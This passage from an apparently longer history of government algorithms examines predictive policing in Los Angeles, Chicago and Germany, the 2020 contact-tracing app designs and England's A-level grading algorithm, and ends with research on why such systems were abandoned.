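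Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups. In a second simulation, they assumed that officers recorded 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The forecasts for the targeted squares then rose further and further above the rest.

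PredPol did not use data on race, and the company said this removed any risk to civil rights, according to The Markup (2021). The Oakland result shows why leaving out race does not remove the risk. If police have patrolled some neighbourhoods much more than others, and those neighbourhoods differ by race, a list of addresses carries much of the same information as data on race.

The company also replied, more persuasively, that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In Los Angeles it covered car theft and theft from cars. Lum answered in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked, that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could compare the police data with a health survey. She said their argument applied to any records that vary with police attention or with residents' willingness to call the police. That is true,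 but the size of the problem depends on who finds the crime.

### Two districts with the same crime

Suppose districts A and B each have 100 drug crimes a month. The police have ten officers for both, and each officer finds five crimes a month wherever they work. Because of past patrols, the records start with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B.

If the chief splits the officers in proportion to the records, six go to A and find 30 crimes, and four go to B and find 20. The records now show 90 crimes in A and 60 in B, still a split of 60% to 40%. However long this continues, the chief cannot learn from the records that the districts are the same.

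If the chief sends all ten officers to the district with the most recorded crime, they find 50 crimes a month in A and none in B. After a year, the recorded totals are 660 crimes in A and 40 in B. PredPol's maps were closer to this rule because they marked only the top twenty squares.

Now suppose that residents of each district also report 20 crimes a month themselves, wherever the officers are.

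| How the chief sends officers | A's share of the records after a year, police-found crime only | A's share with residents' reports added |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the records | 60% | 54% |
| All to the district with more recorded crime | 94% | 76% |

The correct figure in every case is 50%. Residents' reports help under both rules. Under proportional patrols, they would eventually bring the records back to an even split, but they can't fully correct the error when all officers go to one place.

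Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a more general version that includes chance. In their model, one officer goes to a district picked at random, with odds set by the crime records. If a visit finds crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, and the police rely only on what they find, the officer eventually goes to the second district every day. But their formula shows that residents' reports limit this effect. If the reports carry half the weight, the 11% district gets 53.6% of the patrols instead of the 52.4% that would be proportional to its crime rate. For rates of 10% and 20%, the worse district gets 73% instead of 67%. The extra patrols are unfair to the people who live there, but they don't grow until one district gets every patrol.

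When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself, its predictions still strayed from the true crime rates even with plenty of reports from residents. They proposed discarding some of the crimes that officers discover before updating the software, in proportion to the time officers spend in each district. If officers spend 90% of their time in one district, the police would discard 90% of the crimes officers discover there and keep the residents' reports. This remedy assumes that residents everywhere are equally willing to call the police, which they are not.

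The feedback loop between patrols and recorded crime was probably weak in PredPol's use in Los Angeles, because most owners report a stolen car, if only for the insurance. It would be much stronger for drug crime, or for scores like LASER's that counted what officers wrote on cards. Critics often treated these cases as one problem, so the police could dismiss criticism of LASER by pointing to PredPol.

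### Better forecasts, uncertain benefits

PredPol's founders ran the best test of their own software, a trial with the police forces of Los Angeles and Kent, England. Five of the seven people who wrote the 2015 paper on the trial held stock in the company, and the other two worked for those forces.

For the accuracy test, the software and a police analyst each picked twenty squares per shift, and the researchers counted the crimes inside squares the police had not received. The software did better everywhere. Its squares contained 9.8% of the target crimes in the Maidstone area of Kent, against 6.8% for the analyst's, and 4.7% against 2.1% in the Southwest division of Los Angeles. The rare-target problem remains. In Southwest, the software picked about 4,680 squares over 117 days and 46 crimes fell inside them, so roughly 99 squares in 100 had no target crime during the shift. That matters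 less than it would for a spy test, because a wasted patrol does little harm, at least to the police.

The researchers then used the forecasts to guide real patrols in three Los Angeles divisions. On each of 510 days, they randomly chose either the software's map or the analyst's, and officers did not know which they had. On the software's days, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the squares was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4%. The effect for the analysts' maps was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

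The 7.4%, which became the company's best-known result, compares patrolling the software's squares with not patrolling them. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to what works, wrongly presents it as an improvement over patrols that followed the analysts' maps. The estimated effect was 0.98 fewer crimes per 1,000 minutes for the software (standard error 0.43) and 0.47 fewer for the analysts (standard error 0.51). The difference, 0.51, has a standard error of about 0.67, so the trial doesn't establish that either was more effective.

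The researchers chose the maps at random but not the patrol time, which depended on how busy the officers were. Officers have less time to patrol the mapped squares on days with a lot of crime, so crime and patrol time would move in opposite directions even if the patrols prevented nothing. In the Foothill division, where each kind of map guided patrols for 62 days, police recorded 346 target crimes on the software's days and 347 on the analyst's. A trial of that size would miss a modest benefit, so the near-tie doesn't rule one out. The trial is good evidence that the software picked better squares than the analysts did, but weak evidence that this prevented crime.

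Kent's police came to a similar view and dropped PredPol in 2018, saying that it was good at forecasting where crime would happen but that they struggled to show it had reduced crime. In Shreveport, Louisiana, police worked with the RAND Corporation on a different forecasting method. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood found in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* that property crime did not fall compared with ordinary hot-spot policing, but the experiment was small and some districts did not follow the plan.

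The evidence on bias is also mixed. In a second paper on the Los Angeles trial, researchers reported that police did not arrest a higher proportion of minority residents on days when they used the software's forecasts than on days when they used the analysts'. This is evidence against the claim that the software was more biased than the analysts, but both relied on the same police records, so the result can't show that either was fair. The Markup's reporters obtained millions of PredPol forecasts and found that poorer neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents received many more of them than richer, whiter ones. The reporters could not fully determine whether this was because those neighbourhoods had more crime or because more of their crime was recorded.

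In 2023 reporters at the same outlet checked 23,631 forecasts made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a recorded crime of the predicted type. The company's own trial suggests that a good result for squares this small would have been only about 1%. A Plainfield captain told the reporters that his department had hardly used the software, so police acting on the forecasts probably did not lower the rate much by preventing crimes.

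### Three victims out of 405

In *Predictions put into practice*, outside researchers Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) tested the effect of Chicago's list on the people it was supposed to protect. They followed the 426 people on it for a year and compared them with similar people whom the police had left off. Three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list.

People on the police list were 233 times as likely to die by homicide as the average resident. Even so, more than 99% of them survived the year, and more than 99% of the city's homicide victims were not on the list.

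People on the list were no less likely to become victims than people in the comparison group. They were 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though that figure is based on only nine arrests. Police told the researchers that officers searched the list for suspects after shootings. This may have helped solve some crimes, but police had given a different purpose for the list.

Part of the failure came from how the police used the list, not from the model. Commanders got almost no guidance on how to protect anyone, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the management presentations researchers watched. Predicting that someone is in danger does not help him if the only response is a police visit. McDaniel later said that the visit made his neighbours suspect him of being an informer, and that he was shot twice because of it.

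The list's developers said that a later version was far better, and that 29% of its top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If "involved" includes arrests, and police were consulting the list to choose suspects, then being on the list made people more likely to be counted as involved, which inflated the figure.

### How Los Angeles let go

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local group that opposes police surveillance, did more than any scientist to bring the Los Angeles programs under review. In May 2018 it published a critical report and asked for an investigation, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the department, heard hostile testimony in July and ordered its inspector general to examine the programs in August. The police suspended LASER's list of people the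 same month.

The inspector general, Mark Smith, published the review in March 2019. He found that police rarely followed the selection rules. Of the eight police areas he visited, two ignored the points system altogether and five took names from officers informally. Three areas listed people who had been arrested only for property crimes, although the program targeted guns and violence.

Violent crime in LASER's patrol zones fell 5% between 2017 and 2018, compared with 4% outside them. An early study had reported a 56% fall in homicides in a year in the first area to use LASER, but the department's own research partner did the study, and Smith knew of no others. He also found that up to a third of the police time logged in the zones came from cars parked at police buildings inside them.

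He could not measure PredPol's effect. One computer system recorded officers in the Devonshire area spending 3,877 hours in PredPol squares in a year, while another recorded 901. For the Harbor area, the two systems recorded 9 and 373 hours.

Smith's objections were different from Lum and Isaac's. He found that after eight years the department could not say whether the programs worked. He did not find that the software was biased, and he did not recommend abolishing either program. His criticism was less dramatic than an accusation of racial bias, and harder for the police to dispute because it was based on their own records.

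Police Chief Michel Moore then ended the list of "chronic offenders" in a memo that Government Technology's *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit* presents as a concession to the audit and to privacy groups. At an April 2019 hearing, covered in Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*, graduate students from UCLA, where Brantingham taught, asked the commissioners to reject the research behind PredPol. The LAPD kept using PredPol for another year.

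On 15 April 2020 Moore ended the use of PredPol, effective immediately. According to BuzzFeed News, he said he did so because of money, not the activists' concerns. The pandemic had badly damaged the city's budget, and the mayor had frozen new contracts. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) reports that he cited projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

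This explanation does not fully account for the inspector general's finding in March 2019 that the department was getting the software free. The company may have been about to charge for it, or Moore may have counted other costs. The budget crisis was real, and a police chief has little reason to credit activists. But a chief who needs savings will look first at programs that are hard to defend, and the audit had made PredPol one of them. The software would probably have lasted longer without the pandemic, but Moore might well have kept it through the pandemic if Smith had found solid evidence that it cut car theft.

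The department had already announced a new approach, "Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing". The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2020) wrote to the commissioners in July that the new approach continued the same surveillance. The program still uses crime data to direct police to particular places, so it took over LASER's function, even though the points and the list of people are gone. The coalition wanted the police to stop collecting and using the data, which they did not do.

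### Chicago, Santa Cruz and the mathematicians

Chicago's police stopped using their list in November 2019, as federal grant money was running out, but did not tell the public for weeks. By then the scores covered almost 400,000 people. The city's inspector general reported in January 2020 that the scores were unreliable, that the police had not trained officers properly in using them, and that the system could penalise people for arrests that never led to a conviction. RAND's evaluation had been public for more than three years. The evaluation, the inspector general's questions and the end of the grant all gave the police reason to cancel the list.

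In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Its police chief had stopped using the software in 2017, so the council acted to prevent later chiefs from bringing it back. The vote came a month after the murder of George Floyd, when councils across the country were under pressure to restrain the police.

That same month, a group of mathematicians published a letter urging colleagues to stop working with police departments, and more than 1,400 people signed it. Cathy O'Neil, who had signed the letter against extreme vetting, was a co-author. The letter named PredPol and called for public audits of powerful algorithms, but its main argument was about racism and violence in American policing, so a mathematician could sign it without disputing the results of PredPol's field trial. Los Angeles had dropped the software two months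 earlier, so the letter can't explain that decision. It may have made recruiting harder for the company, though there is no good evidence either way.

### An evaluation before the argument

In 2015, police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg began a trial of PRECOBS, a German product that forecast burglaries. Like PredPol, it relied on the principle that burglars return to neighbourhoods where they have succeeded. The state asked the Max Planck Institute for criminal law in Freiburg to evaluate the trial from the start.

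The institute's researcher, Dominik Gerstner, found that any effect was moderate at most and hard to separate from other causes. Burglary was falling in much of Germany at the time, in areas with and without the software. The decline also left PRECOBS with less data, because it needs a recent burglary to forecast the next one. In 2019 the interior ministry ended the program, saying the data were not enough for reliable forecasts.

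This system was cancelled for technical reasons, with almost no campaign against it. It held no scores on individuals, so it alarmed fewer people than Chicago's list did. Officials had also asked for evidence before they had committed much to the system, and had chosen an evaluator with no stake in the result. Los Angeles asked its inspector general for such evidence seven years after it began using PredPol, and by then nobody could reconstruct what the patrols had done.

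### What survived

PredPol kept a number of police customers after changing its name to Geolitica. In 2023, SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter and best known for microphones that detect gunfire, acquired Geolitica's patents and hired its engineers. SoundThinking already had a forecasting product from its 2018 purchase of HunchLab, a PredPol rival. It now sells the combined technology as ResourceRouter, which tells officers where to patrol.

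The new name is more accurate than "predictive policing" and much less alarming. A council that bans predictive policing by name may have to decide whether the ban covers a patrol-scheduling tool. Enough police forces wanted help deciding where to send cars that the companies did not need to win the argument about feedback loops.

### The European ban and Britain's plans

The European Union has gone further than any American city, but only in restricting predictions about people. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment when objective, verifiable facts already link the person to a crime. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban location-based forecasts as well, but member governments resisted and the final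 text left that ban out.

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that predict a person's future crimes solely from their background. That ban would have missed much of the predictive policing that caused trouble in the United States. PredPol forecast the places where crime would happen rather than scoring people. LASER's analysts added up points themselves, so a lawyer could argue that no AI was involved. Chicago's list comes closest to what the ban covers, but its first version predicted who would be a victim. Commanders also reviewed the names before using them, so it would be hard to prove that the predictions were based "solely" on people's backgrounds.

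Britain has no equivalent ban and is expanding police use of AI. In June 2026 it launched a national centre that could free up 3,000 officers by speeding up investigations and automating paperwork, according to IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026). Most of that work is unrelated to forecasting, but in August 2025 the government announced a plan for a live crime map of England and Wales by 2030, with AI to show where crime is likely to happen. *Policing and AI*, from the British research network SPRITE+ Hub, lists hot-spot prediction among the uses that police are already trying. The Ministry of Justice has also studied whether data can predict which offenders will go on to kill, and describes the work as research only.

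*Demand Limits on Police AI*, from the civil liberties group Liberty, calls for binding rules, with independent tests before any force deploys a system, continued monitoring afterwards, and a regulator that can enforce both. These measures would have caught most of what Smith found in Los Angeles.

Knife crime is a main target of the planned map, and where the map shows it will depend on whose records the government uses. Police find most illegally carried knives by searching people, so a map built on those offences would direct officers back to the places they already search, as in Oakland. Most stabbing victims go to hospital, and hospitals count them regardless of where the police have been.

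## Contact-tracing apps and exam grades, 2020

On 19 April 2020, more than 300 academics published a statement about smartphone apps that officials wanted to use to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Few governments had released such apps yet, and the academics feared that some designs would let a state map everyone's social contacts. Within nine weeks, Germany and Britain had both abandoned designs of this kind. That August, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to grade pupils who had sat no exams. Statisticians had been offering the regulator help and raising doubts since the spring, but it changed course only after pupils had received their results.

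### Two ways to trace a contact

Tracing contacts by telephone is slow, and patients can't name the strangers who sat near them on a train. An app can log those encounters using Bluetooth, the short-range radio in phones. Each phone with the app broadcasts a code that changes every few minutes and stores the codes it receives from other phones nearby.

In a centralised app, the health authority knows which phone sent which code. When a user tests positive, that person's phone uploads the codes it has collected, and the authority's server works out whose phones they came from and alerts the owners. A decentralised app does the matching on the phones, as *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) explains:

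1. Each phone generates a new secret key every day and derives its codes from that key.
2. When a user tests positive, the phone uploads its own daily keys, starting from the day the user probably became contagious.
3. Every other phone downloads those keys, recreates the codes and looks for them among the ones it has stored. If it finds a match, it alerts its owner.

*SpreadMeNot* (2020) reports that under the centralised plan Germany first backed, anyone who obtained the authority's encryption keys could have tracked every registered user. In the decentralised design, the server never learns who met whom.

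Governments had decent reasons to want the data. Matthew Gould ran NHSX, the health service technology unit that built Britain's first app. He told Britain's Covid inquiry that anonymised central records would have been enormously valuable for tracking the virus and judging which restrictions worked (Gould 2025, *Witness Statement of Matthew Gould*). Tests were also scarce that spring, so Britain planned to send alerts based on reported symptoms alone, and a central server has a better chance of spotting false reports.

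Decentralised apps also leak information. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) describes criticism by the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay, who argued that these apps create new privacy risks. A shop could log the code of every phone that came through the door next to a camera image of the customer. When an infected customer's phone later published its keys, the shop could work out who was ill. Exploiting this weakness takes a separate effort in each place, whereas a government with a central database already has everyone's records.

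### A ready alternative and a locked phone

The critics offered an alternative, a decentralised protocol called DP-3T. A group led by Carmela Troncoso at the Swiss university EPFL published it in early April after breaking with PEPP-PT, the German-led consortium that favoured central storage. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) lists contributors from universities and institutes across Europe, including Bart Preneel, with whom Troncoso later organised the scientists' letter against the EU's message-scanning proposal. Switzerland released a pilot app based on the protocol on 25 May.

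The *Joint Statement on Contact Tracing* (2020) called for the apps to be voluntary, open to public inspection and limited to containing Covid-19, but did not oppose them as such. Where several designs would work, its signatories wanted governments to choose the one that best protected privacy. They also complained that supporters of central databases were pressing Apple and Google to open up their phones.

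That pressure mattered because an iPhone restricts what an app can do over Bluetooth while the phone is locked in a pocket, which is when a tracing app has to work. Apple refused to lift the restriction for governments. On 10 April it and Google announced a shared system, very similar to DP-3T, that would be built into the phone's own software. They offered it only to national health authorities, and only for decentralised apps that did not collect location data. *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework* (2020) suggests that the companies may have built it to avoid having to give access to any government's app.

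Germany switched to decentralised contact tracing on 26 April, three days after announcing that it would use the PEPP-PT standard, according to Privacy International's *Germany pivots to decentralised contact tracing*. The signatories had publicly attacked that standard over the previous week. But a German government source told Reuters that Apple's refusal had forced the change, Silicon Republic's *Apple’s refusal to budge sees Germany favour decentralised contact tracing* (2020) reports.

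### Britain's field tests

Two days later Gould defended the centralised design to a parliamentary committee. According to Digital Health, he called the choice between central storage and privacy "something of a false dichotomy" and said that waiting for Apple and Google would slow the project considerably. NHSX started a pilot on the Isle of Wight in early May and began building a second version on Apple and Google's system the same week.

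The two versions performed very differently in field tests. Gould and Bailie (2020), in *NHS COVID 19 App*, a briefing to ministers dated 15 June, gave these results:

| | NHSX's own design | Google/Apple version |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts detected, iPhones | 4% | 99% |
| Contacts detected, Android phones | 69% | 99% |
| Distance | average error about 0.5 m, on simulated data | signal strength only |
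| Length of an encounter | often too short | rounded up, sometimes by too much |
| Expected release | early July | mid-August |

If half the users had iPhones, NHSX's design would have detected about 37% of contacts between users. The Google/Apple version could not reliably tell whether two people had been one metre apart or four, so neither version met the minimum requirements. Gould and Bailie still recommended the Google/Apple version because it was the one they thought they could fix. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced the switch on 18 June and blamed Apple for not changing its system.

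### Experts or phone makers?

In Britain the phone makers decided the matter. Gould told the inquiry that technical accuracy determined the choice and that privacy concerns were "secondary". He had reason to play down criticism of his own design, but the June briefing supports his account. It recommends the change because of the test results and hardly mentions privacy. Simon Thompson, who ran the second app, recalls in *Witness Statement of Simon Thompson* (2025) that ten days before the briefing the data protection regulator told Gould that some of its privacy concerns remained unresolved. If Apple had granted the permissions, Britain would probably have launched the centralised app in July.

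France shows what refusing the companies' terms involved. It kept a centralised design and launched it in June 2020, and few people used it.

The experts' influence came earlier, through the design that Apple and Google adopted. The companies might have chosen something similar without DP-3T, because a decentralised system spares them arguments about handing data to governments. But once respected cryptographers had published a decentralised protocol, ministers found it much harder to claim that only a central database would work. The scientists probably deserve more of the credit in Germany, where the privacy dispute was fiercer and the government reversed itself within days, than in Britain.

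Their victory left Apple and Google in charge of a public health decision. *CoVista* (2020) accused the companies of "essentially dictating public policy", partly because they allowed only one app per country or region, which shut out local health services. Michael Veale, a member of the DP-3T group, argued in the Guardian that decentralising data does nothing to reduce the power of whoever controls the phones, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*.

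The warning about mission creep was realistic. In January 2021 Singapore's government admitted that police could use data from the national tracing app in criminal investigations, despite earlier assurances. The evidence is weaker for the claim that privacy would persuade people to use the apps. According to *Digital contact tracing/notification for SARS-CoV-2* (2023), nearly everyone in Singapore adopted the app only when it became the sole way to check in at venues.

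Britain's second app launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020, and by mid-October about 36% of adults had downloaded it. Both people in an encounter need the app, so it would cover only about 13% of contacts (0.36 × 0.36) if users and non-users mixed evenly. Even so, Thompson credits it with preventing 9,600 deaths, an estimate from a 2023 paper by a team that included one of the scientists who first proposed a British app. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* lists poor access for people without suitable technology among the problems identified in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published on 19 November 2026. Both governments count here as having replaced their first design, since the apps went ahead on a different one.

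### Grades from a school's past

England cancelled its summer exams on 18 March 2020. A-levels, which pupils take at about 18, largely decide who goes to which university, so the regulator, Ofqual, needed another source of grades. It asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject without ties.

The teachers' grades would have raised the share of entries at A or A* (the top grade) from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had told Ofqual to keep results close to those of earlier years. There was a fair argument for this, since unadjusted grades would have rewarded pupils with optimistic teachers and penalised those with strict ones. Universities had also made offers assuming that a normal number of applicants would meet them.

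Ofqual set out its method in an interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. For each subject at each school, it calculated the share of pupils who should get each grade:

share = C + r(q − p)

C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in the previous three years. The term q is the share that national patterns predict for this year's class from its GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, p is the same prediction for the earlier classes, and r is the fraction of pupils with GCSE records. Suppose 10% of a school's past pupils got an A*, the predictions are 14% for this year and 12% for earlier years, and 80% of pupils have records. The share of A*s this year is then 10 + 0.8 × (14 − 12) = 11.6%, or about three pupils in a class of 25. The three pupils the teacher had ranked highest would get the grade.

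The teacher's grades did not count in a class of that size. If a school had not produced an A* in three years and this year's class was much like the earlier ones, an outstanding pupil there had almost no chance of getting one. Ofqual then adjusted grade boundaries nationally, which moved some pupils up or down but did not remove this problem.

A school that enters three pupils a year for Latin has too few past results for a reliable prediction. Ofqual therefore used teachers' grades unchanged for classes of about five or fewer, a mixture of teachers' grades and the model for classes of up to 15, and the model alone for larger ones. This was statistically sensible, but it let generous teachers' grades stand in small classes, which are common in private schools. At private schools, the proportion of grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points on 2019, compared with 2 points at comprehensives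 and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

The model lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades, about 280,000 of them. It cut 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three, and raised only 2.2%. When Ofqual tested the method on 2019 results, it reproduced roughly 60% of the real grades. That test used pupils' actual rank order, which teachers in 2020 had to estimate. Exam grades are also imprecise. Ofqual's earlier research had found that only about half of candidates in English language and literature got the grade a senior examiner would have given, though those candidates, unlike pupils in 2020, had sat the exam.

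### The statisticians' offer

In April Sharon Witherspoon, a vice-president of the Royal Statistical Society (RSS), wrote to Ofqual proposing an expert advisory group and put forward two of the society's fellows, including Guy Nason of Imperial College London, according to Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row*. Ofqual had a technical group, but the society thought too few of its members were independent of government and the exam regulators.

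Ofqual said it could consider the two fellows only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. In a letter to the statistics regulator, Deborah Ashby, the society's president, and Witherspoon accepted that advisers should not comment publicly during the work. But they objected that the terms seemed to bar the fellows from discussing the choice of model long after the results were out. Civil Service World's *A-Level row* gives the period as five years.

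Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, disputed this in a letter that Ofqual (2020) published with the agreement. He said that the society had misdescribed the terms and that an email of 3 July had given it assurances about their purpose. Ashby and Witherspoon (2020) replied that the email did not answer their main questions, such as whether the group would keep minutes that the public could request, so that any dissent would be on record. The two sides were still exchanging emails about the terms in early July, about six weeks before the A-level results, and the two fellows never signed.

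The society therefore had to criticise from outside. It raised statistical problems in May, and on 6 August, a week before the A-level results, it published two objections that applied directly to Ofqual's model (Royal Statistical Society, 2020). It wanted regulators to consider adjusting individual pupils' grades instead of relying mainly on rankings and the school's past results. It also pointed out, citing Nason, that teachers' rankings are least certain in the middle of a class. A teacher may have no good reason to rank one pupil twelfth and another thirteenth, but a grade boundary between them gives one a B and the other a C. Ofqual did not publish its full technical report until results day, so nobody outside could check beforehand how large these errors would be.

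### Results day and the reversal

England had a recent warning from Scotland, where the exam authority had published moderated grades on 4 August. Its adjustments had cut the pass rate at Higher, the main university entrance exam, by 15.2 percentage points for pupils from the poorest areas and by 6.9 points for those from the richest. The Scottish government restored the teachers' grades a week later. England still published its own moderated grades on 13 August, with a late promise that pupils could appeal using their mock exam results.

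Pupils who had lost university places protested outside the Department for Education and in Parliament Square, chanting abuse about the algorithm. Conservative MPs complained to ministers, and lawyers prepared court challenges. On 17 August Ofqual and Williamson gave in and let each pupil receive the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher (FE News, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Prime Minister Boris Johnson later blamed a "mutant algorithm", although it had held grades down roughly as the government had asked.

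The society's warnings came well before this decision, but there is little sign that they caused it. Ofqual had known the main objections for months and kept the model. The society asked the statistics regulator for a review the day after the results, and Ed Humpherson, its director general, replied on 18 August, when the policy had already changed. Ministers changed course because of pupils' anger, and Scotland had just shown them an easy way to do so. If Ofqual had involved the statisticians in April, they might have improved the model by using more information about individuals and allowing for uncertain rankings. They could not have made it fair to everyone, because any method that kept national results near 2019's had to lower many of the grades teachers had proposed, without exams to justify the individual changes.

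The app's critics had advantages that the statisticians lacked. They could publish a complete protocol because it required only cryptography and ordinary phones, whereas the government held the school records needed to build a rival grading model. NHSX's app also had to work on phones that NHSX didn't control, and trials showed how well it did so before the national launch. Ofqual could run its formula without anyone's cooperation, and its test on 2019 data could not show how a pupil with an offer from a medical school would react to a grade based on other people's results.

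But both reversals were quick because a substitute already existed. NHSX had been building the second app for six weeks, and Ofqual had all the grades teachers had submitted. Without those grades, ministers in August could have offered little except slow appeals or autumn exams, and the algorithm's results might have stood.

The grading algorithm counts as cancelled. When Covid-19 disrupted exams again in 2021, Williamson promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms", and the share of A and A* grades rose to about 45%. Exams returned in 2022, and by 2023 the share had fallen back to about 27%.

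## What the successful objections had in common

This history covers famous programs, which are a poor sample because ignored warnings about forgotten programs leave few traces. Some researchers have tried to correct for this by comparing dozens of abandoned systems, and economists have run experiments on how officials respond to evidence. Nobody has yet measured how often expert objections succeed, but this work helps show which features of the famous cases matter.

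### Dozens of cases at once

Redden and colleagues found 61 paused or cancelled systems by asking researchers and campaigners and by searching news reports and government websites. They then studied twelve closely, four each in policing, child welfare and fraud detection, and interviewed 23 people. Their collection therefore covers cancellations that somebody had noticed, and the count of 33 North American cases may partly reflect where people were looking.

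Governments often acted late, stopping 31 systems only after putting them into use. Of those, 17 had drawn critical press coverage, and 18 had faced an official review or a legal challenge. Factors such as doubt inside government, protest, press coverage and legal action overlapped so much across the 61 decisions that it is hard to credit any one of them. For example, inspectors, privacy commissioners and other official bodies criticised twelve of the systems, and nearly all of those twelve also had bad press.

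The study's list of factors has no separate category for expert objections. A statistician's published paper would count as criticism from civil society, a government engineer's memo as doubt inside government, and the same argument in a newspaper as media coverage.

Johnson and colleagues built a timeline for each of their 40 campaigns and found six phases, which can overlap or repeat. People learn that a system exists or does harm ("discovery"), and critics then investigate it ("diagnosis"), publicise what they find ("dissemination") and argue with its owner ("dialogue"). A "decision" follows, and "death" covers what happens after an owner gives a system up. Experts contribute most to diagnosis, which can be difficult because outsiders often cannot run the software. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers got round this by having nurses fill in sample assessments for 1,200 patients,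 which they used to estimate what a proposed home care algorithm would do.

They also named seven factors that affected whether an owner abandoned a system and how long it took:

- whether the people affected use the system themselves or are merely subject to it;
- what the owner hopes to gain from it;
- how many other systems and procedures depend on it;
- whether the public knows about it;
- whether outsiders can test it;
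- how visible the criticism is;
- whether lawmakers, regulators or courts are willing to act.

Government programs are hard to stop largely because other systems depend on them. A company can switch off a chatbot in an afternoon, but when courts ruled against algorithms that set home care hours for disabled people, officials had to rush to train human assessors. Those cases took years, and the lawyers for patients in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time.

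Neither study shows how often objections work. Redden and colleagues collected only systems that governments had stopped, so they had no failed campaigns for comparison. Johnson and colleagues included 16 systems that were still in use, but they chose cases that had plenty of public documents and covered a range of subjects, so their 24 successes out of 40 can't be read as a general success rate. Both studies relied mainly on public information.

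*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) suggests how much that can distort the picture. The researchers found 91 abandoned systems, public and private, in a database of 2,109 AI incidents. Owners had already deployed 85% of them. Ethical concerns contributed in 81 cases and shortages of money, time or skill in only four. The researchers then asked people who build AI systems about projects they had known from the inside, and the respondents described twelve that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned. In these 17 projects, development problems such as poor data or weak performance came up 14 times, resource shortages nine times and ethical concerns three times.

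The survey was small and its respondents volunteered, but the contrast is large enough to take seriously. Journalists and campaigners record scandals but rarely hear about tools that a sceptical engineer talked a manager out of building. The public cases therefore probably make protest look more important than it is relative to quiet technical doubts.

### Robodebt and Oregon's child welfare tool

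People could find the flaw in Australia's robodebt system without technical expertise. The system compared the income that people on benefits had reported with their tax records. Those records gave annual totals, which the system spread evenly over 26 fortnights unless people could document their actual pay. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits in the second half. The average is $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count $13,000 as unreported income.

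The government kept robodebt for nearly four years, through official reviews, hostile press coverage and a campaign called Not My Debt, until legal challenges ended it in 2019. Redden and colleagues describe people losing their homes in the meantime. The flaw's simplicity did not help much, because the government stood to collect the debts and the system gave officials no natural moment to reconsider. The system sent notices automatically, and each person who disputed one was arguing about a single debt, which an official could correct without changing the method.

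Oregon's child welfare department behaved very differently. It had spent four years piloting software that estimated the risk of maltreatment to help staff decide which reports to investigate. In 2022 the Associated Press published a story about racial disparities in a similar tool in Pennsylvania. Senator Ron Wyden, whose amendment had begun the shutdown of Total Information Awareness, immediately asked the Oregon department about bias in its software. Two weeks after the story, according to Johnson and colleagues, the department decided to stop.

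Oregon dropped the tool within two weeks, so quickly that officials may well have had doubts already. Staff used the tool for advice and could screen reports without it, and the department had another screening method available. Oregon could therefore drop it easily, whereas the Australian government, to end its program, would have had to admit that it had demanded money from people who didn't owe it.

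### What moves officials

Experiments can isolate the effect of evidence on a decision, though so far only for small decisions. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues randomly invited about half of 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that tax reminder letters get more people to pay. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the uninvited towns were using the letters. Attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points, but only 38% of the invited mayors came, so being invited raised it by about four points.

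Politicians can act on research, but the mayors heard good news about something they could add, reminder letters that are cheap and easy to send. Expert objections are usually bad news about something officials are already doing.

Many American states offer small payments to families who open a college savings account. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (Briscese and List, 2024) reports a trial covering 734,070 people in Illinois, in which the payments did not increase participation. The researchers then surveyed state officials who run such programs, most of whom had expected the payments to work, and told a random group of them the result. The informed officials wanted to spend less on expanding the payments and more on evaluating them, but they also became less keen on policy experiments in general. President Nixon had reacted similarly, on a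 much larger scale, when he dismantled his science advisory system.

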